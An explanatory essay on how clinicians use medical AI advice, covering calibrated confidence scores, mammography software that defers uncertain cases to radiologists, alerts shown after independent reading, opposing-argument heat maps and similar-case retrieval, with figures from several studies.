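A confidence score can help a clinician tell reliable answers from unreliable ones if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the system is right. For example, nine in ten answers given with 90% confidence should be correct.

Suppose a system is right 95% of the time. It reports 99% confidence in four-fifths of its answers and 79% in the rest, and both figures are accurate. A clinician who is right 85% of the time in both groups should follow the system when its confidence is high and use her own judgment when it is low. She would then make 380 errors in 10,000 cases, compared with 500 if she always followed the system. The benefit shrinks if the cases that are hard for the system are also hard for her. If she were right in only 75% of the low-confidence cases, she would do better to follow the system there too, although the low score might still prompt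 her to order another test.

Confidence scores are hard to calibrate. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, cites earlier research that found modern neural networks are often wrong when their confidence is high. Fregosi reports an experiment by Cabitza's group in which well-calibrated scores made people more accurate and less likely to follow bad advice or reject good advice. Badly calibrated scores had the opposite effect. A hospital therefore has to test the confidence scores on its own patients, just as it tests the answers.

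People don't always use the scores well either. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified images of blood cells with a model's prediction and an uncertainty score. When the prediction was wrong, they still agreed with it in 12 of 30 responses. In a study of breast cancer diagnosis, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), low confidence did make participants agree with the AI less often and take longer over the diagnosis. Spending extra time on doubtful cases is reasonable, but confidence scores can't protect patients from wrong answers given with high confidence.

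### Systems that decline uncertain cases

Software can also answer only when its confidence is high and leave other cases to people. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a test of this on 41,469 old Dutch screening examinations. For each one, the software estimated the probability of cancer and how uncertain that estimate was. If the uncertainty was low, the software alone decided whether to recall the woman. Otherwise, two radiologists read the mammogram as usual.

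The software decided 38% of the examinations, which reduced the radiologists' reading by the same share. Recalls and cancer detection hardly changed from ordinary double reading, with recalls going from 23.9 to 23.6 per 1,000 examinations and detected cancers from 6.7 to 6.6. The uncertainty estimate was informative, since the software's AUC was 0.96 for results classed as certain and 0.87 for those classed as uncertain. Younger women with dense breasts more often had uncertain results, so more of their mammograms would have gone to radiologists.

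The procedure would have missed one cancer that screening found, because the software would have decided alone. A 52-year-old woman had calcium specks that turned out to be an early cancer confined to the milk ducts, and the software classified her mammogram as normal with very high confidence. One of the two radiologists also called it normal, but the other disagreed, and arbitration led to a recall.

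If the software declines uncertain cases, it avoids the errors that its uncertainty estimate predicts, but no one reviews the individual cases it decides. A hospital can find mistakes in those cases only by checking many patients over time. The test also used mammograms from 2003 to 2018, and new machines could make the uncertainty estimates unreliable as easily as the scores.

### Judging before seeing the advice

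If a clinician records her own judgement before she sees the software's answer, she can't copy it, and she knows to look again at any case where the two disagree.

In the German study, the radiologist first reads the mammogram without help from the software, Vara. If she calls it normal and Vara's suspicion score is very high, an alert appears with a box around the suspicious area, and she has to decide whether to change her mind. This "safety net" alert appeared 2,233 times among 260,739 women. Radiologists accepted it 1,077 times, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. About 38% of these recalls found cancer, compared with 14.5% of all recalls in the AI group.

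The extra time was modest. The median reading took 99 seconds when Vara's score was high enough for an alert and 30 seconds when Vara made no prediction. If every alert had taken 99 seconds, the radiologists would have spent about 61 hours on them, or 18 minutes for each cancer found. The radiologists also rejected 1,156 alerts, and nobody will know how many of those women had cancer until the follow-up is complete.

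The AI system Vara labels more than half of all mammography examinations "normal", and the radiologist sees this label in her list before she opens the images. She reads each of these examinations in a median of 16 seconds. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* acknowledges that such labels may exploit automation bias to reduce unnecessary recalls. Radiologists still found 20 cancers among the examinations labelled normal, but the label could have led them to overlook others.

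Another arrangement withholds the advice for longer. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's result. Examinations that the software scored 10, its highest score, then went to a consensus meeting, where the radiologists could see the result. This keeps the software from influencing either of the first readings, but it saves no reading time and adds cases to the meeting.

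A drawback of judging first is that people may become attached to their initial answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) showed participants an AI's answer partway through a task. Each extra point of confidence beforehand lowered their odds of adopting a conflicting answer by about 42%. With the AI's answer, they were right 49.8% of the time. They had been told that the AI was right about 76% of the time, and they would have done much better by copying it.

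A fixed rule can also combine two independent judgements, so that the clinician doesn't have to settle the disagreement herself. *Process over Skill* (Cabitza, 2026) tested nine such rules, combining the judgements of 16 radiologists with those of a simulated AI on spine X-rays. With the best rules, accuracy reached 97% for the stronger radiologists and 92% for the weaker ones. The weaker radiologists gained most, while the stronger ones gained little and sometimes did worse. The rules need accurate information about how good the radiologist and the AI each are, which again has to come from checking many cases.

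### The judicial protocol

The judicial protocol from Cabitza's group gives the clinician arguments for two opposing diagnoses instead of a recommendation. This is meant to keep her thinking about the patient when she might otherwise just accept an answer.

In the 2025 study by Cabitza and colleagues, eight spine surgeons and eight radiologists looked for fractures in 18 difficult spine X-rays. They first diagnosed each X-ray alone, then saw two heat maps of it, one highlighting evidence for a fracture and the other evidence against. They could then change their answer. Overall accuracy rose by 0.24. If that is a share of all answers, each person made about four more correct diagnoses on average.

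The gain was significant for experienced clinicians but not for less experienced ones, who may have found two conflicting maps hard to weigh. Fregosi notes that 57% of participants rated the maps useful.

The study compared each person's answers before and after seeing the maps, so some of the improvement may have come from looking at a hard X-ray twice. No group received an ordinary recommendation, so the study can't show whether two opposing arguments work better than one accurate answer. Fregosi predicted that in a later experiment a single recommendation would produce higher accuracy, while the judicial protocol would give clinicians a stronger sense of responsibility.

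That later experiment does compare the judicial protocol with a single recommendation, but Fregosi and colleagues were still collecting data in 2025. All participants use the single recommendation for five cases and then the judicial protocol for five others, so practice or tiredness could affect the comparison, as the researchers acknowledge.

The two arguments also aren't faithful explanations. Fregosi describes them as persuasive justifications that need not be factual, and one always supports a wrong diagnosis. The protocol can help a clinician who has overlooked a possibility but would recognise it once she saw it, though it can't help much when both arguments look equally good to her. It also requires her to study two arguments for every patient.

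### Similar cases instead of an answer

In an earlier experiment, the group used real past cases in place of arguments. In *Never tell me the odds*, Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024) asked 16 orthopaedists, ten specialists and six trainees, to judge 18 spine X-rays. After each first diagnosis, the software showed the two most similar past cases with the same diagnosis and the most similar case with the opposite one. It gave no recommendation or probability.

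The doctors changed only 16 of their 288 diagnoses. They corrected 11 of their 61 errors and introduced five new ones, so accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, which could easily be chance. No trainee became more accurate, although the trainees rated the similar cases as more useful than the specialists did. Two of the three cases on the screen always supported the doctor's first diagnosis, which may have made it harder to abandon.

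Similar cases don't seem to help doctors catch wrong advice either. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) gave 69 physicians an AI diagnosis for chest X-rays, sometimes with four confirmed examples of that diagnosis. When the AI was right, the physicians were right 69% of the time with the examples and 64% without them. When the AI was wrong, they were right 27% of the time either way. Without any AI, they were right on 24% of those same X-rays, so the X-rays may simply have been hard to diagnose.

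Cabitza and colleagues withhold both answers and probabilities because they suspect that ready-made answers lead to dependence and deskilling, though they accept that this still needs strong evidence. If the software is very accurate, withholding its answers could lead to many more errors. The orthopaedists made 55 errors with the similar cases, whereas a system that was right about 95% of such X-rays would have made about 14. To justify withholding the answers, protecting doctors' skills would have to prevent enough later errors to make up for the difference, and an experiment with 18 X-rays per doctor is too short to measure that.
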